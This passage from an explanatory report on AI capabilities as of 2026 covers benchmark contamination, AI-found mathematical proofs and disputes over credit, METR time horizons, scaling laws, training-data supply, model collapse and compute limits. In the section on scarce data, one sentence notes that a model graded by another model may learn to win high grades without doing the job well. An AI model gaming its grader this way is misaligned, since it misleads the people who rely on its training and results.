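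Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that includes private code to limit contamination. Leading models solved only about 23% of its problems when it came out, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination accounts for only part of the gap, and the size of that part is unknown.

Other findings also suggest contamination. Landgrebe and Smith report a 2024 study in which some commercial models could guess a wrong answer option that the researchers had hidden from a multiple-choice question, which is hard to do without having seen the question before. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, which had been online for longer. People did better on the 2025 edition. A review of 55 studies, which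 Landgrebe and Smith also cite, found no method that reliably detects every kind of contamination.

Landgrebe and Smith write that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but are not evidence that it is impossible. But they predict that machines will fail on tests with constantly renewed, hidden material, and cite Apple's puzzles in support.

### Problems that models have not seen

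Results on new problems are mixed. In June 2025 Marcus pointed to LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems designed to resist contamination. Models at the time solved none of its hard problems. But scores on the ARC tests, which also use hidden tasks, have since risen sharply. Most AI systems stayed below 20% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. The ARC Prize Foundation has since verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gains on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3 count against the prediction that models will fail whenever the material is new.

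Even when a test's games are hidden, a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar ones. The model may then become good at this type of game without becoming much better at learning in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost perfect on the coloured grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but its preview version scored only 0.37% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. Testers therefore need new *kinds* of task, as well as new examples of the old kind, to find out how general a skill is.

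Private tests can also leak, because testers have to send the tasks to a company's model to run them. Open research problems avoid this because they have no answer to leak. If the 3-SAT method of October 2026 survives review, no model can have copied it from an answer key, but reviewers still have to establish how much of the work came from people and how much from earlier papers.

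## What AI systems have done in research up to 2026

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems set by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this a misrepresentation. The site labels a problem open if Bloom doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. This was useful, but it produced no new mathematics. Weil deleted the post.

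Just over a year later, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If these results are correct and nobody had found them before, they test the claim that machines cannot produce anything new.

### New results from old tools

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* dots on a sheet of paper can be exactly one inch apart. Nine dots spaced an inch apart in a line give 8 pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12. A finer grid with carefully chosen spacing gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant. This grows only slightly faster than *n*, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does significantly better.

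In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a better arrangement. The model built a grid in a higher-dimensional space and mapped it onto the plane. Several mathematicians checked the proof but saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*.

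The tools already existed, but apparently nobody had applied them to this problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Most experts had believed Erdős was right and tried to prove it. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought the experts who examined the answer would have found it themselves if they had spent the same time looking for a counterexample. Those experts also recognised very similar ideas in earlier papers that the model had not credited.

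In July OpenAI announced a proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, which dates from the 1970s and concerns networks of points and links. On a cube, the edges around each face form a loop, and every edge belongs to exactly two of these six loops. The conjecture is that every network has a set of loops like this, unless it contains a link whose removal would split it apart. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced the proof in just under an hour, running 64 agents in parallel.

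According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, Bloom called the proof "very nice" and thought someone could have discovered it in the 1980s. He traced its main ideas to a 1983 paper that OpenAI did not cite. He suspected people had tried the obvious version of the key step, seen it fail and given up, whereas the AI kept trying small variations. Mathematicians had not yet fully verified the proof. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT said he expected more "supposedly 'hard' problems" to have easy solutions, because a reputation for difficulty discourages people from trying.

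At the start of August OpenAI published solutions to ten further problems, with versions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It claimed that nobody had improved the main result on any of them for at least a decade, and that each solution had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

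### Navier-Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether its speed in the equations can become infinite, which they call a blowup. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

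On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which gives a proof that a blowup can happen, along with a Lean version. The proof's example uses an outside force acting on a fluid that starts at rest, and the prize rules allow such a force. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*. Clay first responded that the problem had "apparently been settled", but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried".

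Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* explains that the approach came from mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a blowup in the related Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their unpublished work, including drafts they had kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

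OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen this work. But it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* quotes another OpenAI statement, that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way", but outsiders cannot check either statement.

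Buckmaster and Alpöge had also relied on AI, so Buckmaster's suspicion, even if correct, would not rule out a contribution from AI. On 20 November they claimed a stronger result, a blowup with no outside force. Their paper depends on a file of numerical data that they did not release with it, so nobody outside the team could fully check the proof.

### From the October release to the Riemann hypothesis

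On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of results. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, and nearly all the published results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Many have Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that a check found all the Lean proofs internally consistent, but this does not confirm that each one proves the theorem stated in its title. The claimed refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed later that month.

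The October manuscript proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. Mathematicians have a good formula for how many primes there are below a number *x*, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the formula's error to the zeros of the zeta function, the complex numbers where that function equals zero. If no zero has a real part above θ, the error is at most about *x*^θ, apart from a logarithmic factor. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would make the error at most roughly 10 billion for *x* = 10²⁰. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1.

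Specialists had worked through this proof by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Jonathan Keating of Oxford said the proof uses many things "people had toyed with" but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

In the summer, Claude tried 650 ideas for proving the Riemann hypothesis. None of them worked, but the attempt produced a smaller result about the zeros. James Maynard, a Fields medallist, told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, which he had found with Claude by a different method.

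The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis exactly as Lean's standard library states it, and several independently written checkers accepted every step. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that by 25 November a team at Anthropic had used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, which Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then checked. These independent checks make an error very unlikely.

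It is harder to establish how much of the proof is new and who contributed what. In the announcement, which Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to a setting where he could combine two ideas from a simpler problem, one of which was itself new. He said Claude then "far outpaced" him. For example, for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of √*X* transformations, a step that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. The argument also builds on an older one by Sergei Stepanov for a related problem.

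Keating's first impression was that the ideas are "completely different" from those in the October proof, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. Rubinstein has explained the core of the argument in 15 steps, which link the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions. Two longer reconstructions run to more than 1,000 pages each, but AI wrote much of the text and nobody had independently reviewed either in full by the end of November, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

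De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight, and that the AI's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis (RH) does not. By that definition, the same code could become a proof later, once someone had explained it. The number theorist Frank Calegari accepts in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that a result can now be proved without being understood, and concludes that "the work on RH can begin".

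### Failures and selective reporting

Bloom pointed out in July that AI companies try many problems at once and report only the successes. The October release is more informative because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. If each of the 372 groups covers one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9% of them. The true rate could be higher or lower, since a group may cover several problems and some of the results are only partial.

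Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, a test on 68 open problems with a fixed budget, gives a lower figure. AI solved two of them, about 3%, which would have been a remarkable result a year earlier. Even if the 68 were a random sample of such problems, the success rate across all of them could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. AI will therefore usually fail to solve the particular problem a mathematician needs answered.

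Selection explains less in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a test of AI. Few expected a machine to pass it so soon. Only weeks earlier, Terence Tao had suggested 2050 as the date. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

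AI has done worse on research that no program can grade. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and companies have released stronger models since July, but the cases show that an agent can complete the engineering and still not produce research that specialists accept.

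### Reliability over long tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how an AI model's success rate depends on task length. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. The task length at which the curve passes 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR later estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more.

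A system that fails half the time is of limited use unless its failures are easy to spot. In December 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. If the model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be 289 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 93 minutes. METR's estimate is much lower, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and the model fails at some short ones.

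These figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for that 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon doubles about every 4.2 months. At that pace, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would reach a full working day in about a year and a half.

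As in the Tower of Hanoi, small error rates compound over long tasks. Suppose a system gets each step wrong 0.1% of the time, and one error ruins the result. A check that catches 99% of errors, after which the system repeats the step, makes a large difference:

| Steps | Chance of success without a check | Chance of success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
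| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the check misses all kinds of error equally often. In practice, a model that checks its own work may repeat its mistake.

Lean rejects proofs with faulty logic, so a mathematician can use a very unreliable model. If only one attempt in 1,000 yields a valid proof, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of yielding at least one. A higher error rate means more attempts are needed, but it hardly affects whether an accepted proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean. A researcher in those fields may need an expensive experiment to find out which of 3,000 suggestions is right.

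### Which impossibility claims survive

The unit-distance result refutes the claim that a machine cannot produce anything that no person had before. Experts checked the result, and the model cannot have copied it from people, most of whom believed the opposite. The result arguably meets Mappouras and Rossides' definition of AGI, which requires something new to the field, but their theorem concerns only what is new to the algorithm.

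The claim that machines only recombine known ideas fits most of the results up to October. In May the mathematician Daniel Litt thought groundbreaking new ideas were still beyond language models. The Riemann proof weakens this view, although Alpöge's guidance makes it hard to say how much. Tao said in March that such a proof would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If specialists confirm that the link to elliptic curves and theta functions is such a connection, recombination can produce what mathematicians most wanted from the problem.

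None of this contradicts the theorems of Gödel and Turing. Every proof that Lean accepts is a derivation in a fixed formal system, and a program that listed all derivations in order of length would eventually have reached a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though not in any practical amount of time. Nor does this affect Penrose's argument, because he did not deny that machines could prove difficult theorems within such a system.

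The research record also provides little evidence of how well AI systems perform across the range of tasks that AGI would have to cover. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

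## The supply of training data

A model may be far better at mathematics than at planning a wedding partly because of the data it learned from. A language model gets most of its knowledge from text that people wrote, and the supply of that text is limited. If progress depends on ever larger collections of text, it could stall when the text runs out.

### How much text a model needs

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

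*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are fitted constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) gives a corrected fit in which α and β are both roughly 0.35.

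Training takes about *C* = 6*ND* FLOP, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model must be trained on less text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending extra compute mainly on size. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which used about the same compute but had four times as many parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

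With *D* = 20*N*, the formula for compute gives *D* = √(20*C*/6). The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the rule, a run of that size would need about 41 trillion tokens, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion. Developers would reach the larger size in under four years if training compute kept growing at its recent rate. The larger token figure is a long extrapolation, because the experiments in which Hoffmann and colleagues compared models at fixed compute budgets went up to only 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute grows.

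Developers have since moved away from the rule. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but the rule ignores the cost of running the finished model. A smaller model that has learned from more text is cheaper every time someone uses it. Epoch AI has collected the ratios for models whose developers disclose them:

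| Model | Released | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 484 |

("Active" matters for models like Kimi K2, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token.)

For a given amount of compute, the text needed grows with the square root of the ratio of tokens to parameters. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need 129 trillion tokens at 200 tokens per parameter, compared with 41 trillion at 20. But some of a run's compute no longer goes into training on text. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks, have started to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. If half the compute goes to those stages, the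 run at 20 tokens per parameter would need 29 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion.

### How much text there is

The standard estimate of the supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). They started from the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. When they allowed for the uncertainty in each number, their central estimate was 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

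They then adjusted for quality and repetition. Only 10% to 40% of web text seems good enough for training, but developers can use the same text several times. In the estimate, this reuse multiplies the supply by three to five. The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure includes repetition, so the amount of distinct usable text is much smaller, roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens.

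The 41 trillion tokens fit easily within the effective stock. The 820 trillion are nearly three times the central estimate but still inside the interval. Training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and Villalobos and colleagues estimated an 80% chance that developers would start using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. If developers trained models on five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule gives, the median moved up from 2028 to 2027.

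In 2022 Epoch AI expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It revised this forecast after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than curated collections, and that repeating data does little harm. It appears not to have published a new estimate of the stock of text since that revision. In 2025 its report *AI in 2030* said that finding enough data for the largest training runs of 2030 might be hard, but that images, video and model-written data should make up the difference.

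Elon Musk went further in January 2025, saying that AI companies had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" during the previous year, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. Disclosed datasets do not support this. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released a few months later, on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the effective stock. Most leading companies keep their figures secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much they have used.

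Musk may be closer to the truth about the *best* text. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reported in July 2026 that AI companies have been buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million. A million books of 100,000 tokens each contain only 0.1 trillion tokens, so the companies are presumably after quality.

More text would not delay the date by much. Private messages and closed platforms such as Facebook could raise the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this would gain only about a year and a half because demand grows so fast. Using this text would also seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write would be no better, since ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

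Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock of images is equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and the stock of video to 1,350 trillion. Adding both to the indexed web would roughly quadruple the raw supply, which would again extend it by less than two years at 2.4-fold annual growth. It is also unclear how much a model learns about law or chemistry from a second of video. In one study they cite, training a model on an even mix of text and other data, including images, did improve its performance on text.

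### Getting more out of the same text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repetition is worth. If a model goes through the same text *k* times, their fitted formula makes this equivalent to one pass through

1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(*k* − 1)/15.4))

times as much fresh text.

| Passes | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times |
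| 16 | 10.6 times |
| 40 | 15.2 times |
| Unlimited | 16.4 times |

Four passes over the same text are thus almost as good as fresh text, and after about 40 passes, more repetition adds nothing. Sixteen passes over 77 trillion tokens of distinct text could be worth the 820 trillion fresh tokens, and that much distinct text probably exists.

The formula overestimates the benefit of many passes, though. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens and found that the loss eventually rises, because the model starts to memorise its text. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen this too, but left out most of those runs when they fitted the formula. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for memorisation. They conclude that beyond a certain point, a developer should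 spend extra compute on a larger model instead of more passes.

Enlarging a model without adding data helps only up to a point. When model and data are in balance, the terms *A*/*N*^α and *B*/*D*^β are about equal, so even an infinitely large model removes only half of the avoidable loss. Halving both terms would take about seven times as many parameters and seven times as many tokens, and therefore about 50 times the compute. Unlimited model size thus reduces loss no more than balanced training with about 50 times the compute. Villalobos and colleagues similarly put the gain at up to two orders of magnitude.

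Changes to the training method can relax these limits. One is stronger weight decay, which makes memorisation harder by shrinking a model's parameters slightly at every step. Lovelace and colleagues found that setting it much higher than usual reduced the memorisation penalty by about 70%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* combined stronger weight decay with averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, and reached the same loss as the standard method with about a fifth of the data. Another option is to train a model to fill in randomly hidden words instead of always predicting the next one, so that each pass through the text is a different exercise. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues reported in 2025 that such models, known as diffusion language models, can train on the same text about 100 times with little loss of value.

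A fivefold saving would cover much of the 820 trillion tokens. But 200 million tokens is about 1/200,000 of what a run like Grok 4's would need, and nobody has published a test of these methods near that scale.

### Text written by models

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. In 2024 OpenAI's systems alone reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model trained on other models' output may get worse.

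In a study published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The text deteriorated with each generation, an effect they called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church building had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

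When language models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare facts tend to disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in 1% of sentences, and each generation learns only from 100 sentences that the previous one wrote. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, no later generation can recover the fact. Real datasets are far larger, but they also contain far rarer facts, which can be lost in the same way.

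Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that the collapse comes from throwing the old data away. They repeated the experiment with language models, with models of molecules and with image models, but added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing it. The models no longer collapsed. In a simple statistical model, they could also show why. If each generation replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after 100 generations it is 100 times the original error. If the data accumulate, the error is at most

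1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the original, however many generations follow. The two results are compatible. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found that keeping just 10% of the original data made the decline much smaller.

Developers still have the text that people wrote before 2022, so they can avoid the kind of collapse in the *Nature* experiment. Getting new human-written text is harder. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites a Pew finding that more than a third of the web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship. Some sources of human writing are also shrinking. Monthly questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow fell from over 200,000 to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026). Developers training a future model may find little human discussion of a programming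 language released in 2027.

To improve a model rather than just prevent collapse, generated text has to be better than what the model would write unaided, so someone or something has to select it. Infobae's *Elon Musk advierte sobre el límite de datos disponibles* (2026) lists several well-known models that learned partly from generated data, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Microsoft's Phi-4. Microsoft reported that Phi-4 outperformed its teacher model, GPT-4, on science and mathematics questions. Careful selection can therefore produce a model that is better than its teacher, at least in subjects where good answers are easy to tell from bad ones.

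### Tasks with checkable answers

In such subjects, a developer can replace human text with trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning:

1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check.
2. Let the model make many attempts.
3. Adjust its parameters so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.
4. Repeat with new problems.

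DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in 2017 in a similar way, by playing against itself with no data except the rules. In January 2025 DeepSeek applied the method to a language model without showing it any worked solutions during this stage of training. The model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 16% to over 70%.

This kind of reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute for the information it yields. A model may write 20,000 tokens in one attempt and get at most one bit of feedback, which is whether the final answer was right. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be within its reach. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that the method mostly makes models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. When they allowed hundreds of attempts per problem, the original models solved at least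 as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning. However, their evidence comes from early 2025, when developers spent much less compute on this stage than they did later.

Where a program can check answers, the supply of data depends mainly on the supply of compute. Genewein and colleagues expect a shortage of data to slow progress rather than stop it, and Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* takes a similar view. The case for this view is weaker for skills where a program can't check the answers.

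### Where data stay scarce

No program can check whether a lesson taught a pupil anything, or whether a company chose the right strategy. Developers can ask experts to grade a model's attempts, but experts are slow and expensive. Another model can do the grading, but the model being trained may then learn to get high grades instead of doing the job well. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of fast, general and trustworthy feedback the "evaluation problem" and list it as a separate possible bottleneck. Long tasks make the problem worse, because a project that takes a year to succeed or fail produces only one result a year.

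Rare events provide little training data. A disease that affects one person in a million has about 70 patients in a country the size of Britain, and repeating their data in training or using more compute cannot add new cases. A simulation can generate any number of artificial patients, but they will have only the symptoms that its designers already knew about.

Physical work has no equivalent of the web. People have described in writing how to fold a shirt, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces in their fingers while doing it. Robotics companies therefore collect their own data, often by having people steer robots by hand. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot model called π0 on about 10,000 hours of such recordings, which is roughly five years of full-time work for one person. A year later another company, Generalist AI, reported having 270,000 hours of data. By comparison,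 a person would need about 800 million hours to read the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. Robots can also practise in simulation, which has worked well for walking but less well for handling cloth or food, which are hard to simulate accurately.

### How little a person needs

A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, or about 125 million tokens. Llama 3 was trained on 120,000 times as many. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, objects that this comparison leaves out what children see. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and, at two megabytes a second, has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much data as 30 trillion tokens of text. But most of this visual data is repetitive, and blind children learn to talk at nearly the normal age, so sight cannot be the main reason children learn language from so few words.

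Another suggestion is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. The human genome holds no more than about 750 megabytes, most of which has nothing to do with the brain. This is far too small to be a store of facts about the world, but it could contain a good inductive bias, or built-in preference for certain patterns.

People are therefore evidence that a much more efficient learner is physically possible, and no theorem about learning rules out building one. Engineers don't yet know how, but their methods are improving. According to research that Villalobos and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, partly because of better use of data. A method a thousand times as efficient as today's would reduce the 820 trillion tokens to less than one trillion, though it would still need over 100 times as much text as a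 child does.

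## The supply of computing power, electricity and money

The computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold each year for over a decade. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024, examines four things that could end this growth: shortages of electricity, chips or data, and delays in communication between chips.

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) | Main assumption |
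|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 gigawatts (GW), spread over several US sites |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2024 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, including images and video |
| Delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Batches of text that grow with the model |

Electricity was the limit that Epoch AI expected to matter first. It worked out the demand like this:

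1. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the whole cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW).
2. Fourfold annual growth leads to runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, which is 5,000 times as much.
3. By then chips should be four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic should double the efficiency again, and runs should last three times as long. Together, these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24.
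4. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or roughly 6 GW.

Epoch AI expected US data centres to have 90 GW of power in 2030, of which other uses would take 60 GW. If the leading company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into a single training run, that run would have 8 GW. The well-known figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is the size of run that the trend predicts, and Epoch AI found that the supply would probably be just large enough for it.

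### Two years later

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 MW. That is close to the lower end of the 2024 study's estimate of 1 to 5 GW for a single campus by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024. Colossus 1 started with about 100,000 H100s, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million of them. If the record kept doubling at this pace, one site would have that much capacity by early 2029.

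Permits may slow this down more than the price of electricity does. The 2024 study estimated that power would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030, and that a company can build a gas plant in under two years. But new power plants in the US waited five years on average for a grid connection, and a transmission line takes about ten years. Some companies avoid the wait by generating power on site, as xAI did in Memphis with gas turbines. Local opposition is harder to avoid. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by *The Economist* that found such opposition ended at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

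The computing power of the AI chips sold each year has grown about as fast as Epoch AI expected. Its 2024 study assumed that manufacturers would make 30% to 100% more AI chips each year and that each new chip would be 44% faster, so the total computing power sold would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI now puts the growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold. The study named high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor, as one of the two main bottlenecks. The shortage has since spread to ordinary memory. In late 2025, the memory manufacturer SK Hynix reported that it had already sold its 2026 output, and its competitor Micron decided to give up its consumer brand to supply data centres.

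Growth of 2.5-fold a year is slower than the fourfold annual growth of the largest training runs. If both continued, a run that took 2% of the world's AI computing today would take 13% in four years. Companies may not want to devote so much of their capacity to a single run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other work. Epoch AI has estimated that training, experiments and serving users each take about a third of AI's electricity. The 2024 study's assumption that a company would put 80% of its capacity into one run therefore looks high, and the largest run of 2030 could be well below 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP even if the supply could support a run of that size.

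Money could run short too. The 2024 study mentioned reports of a $100 billion data-centre project called Stargate. OpenAI and its partners planned to spend $500 billion over four years when they announced Stargate in January 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that its spending grows fourfold a year. Four more years of that growth would bring Anthropic's spending to about $10 trillion a year, a third of the annual output of the United States.

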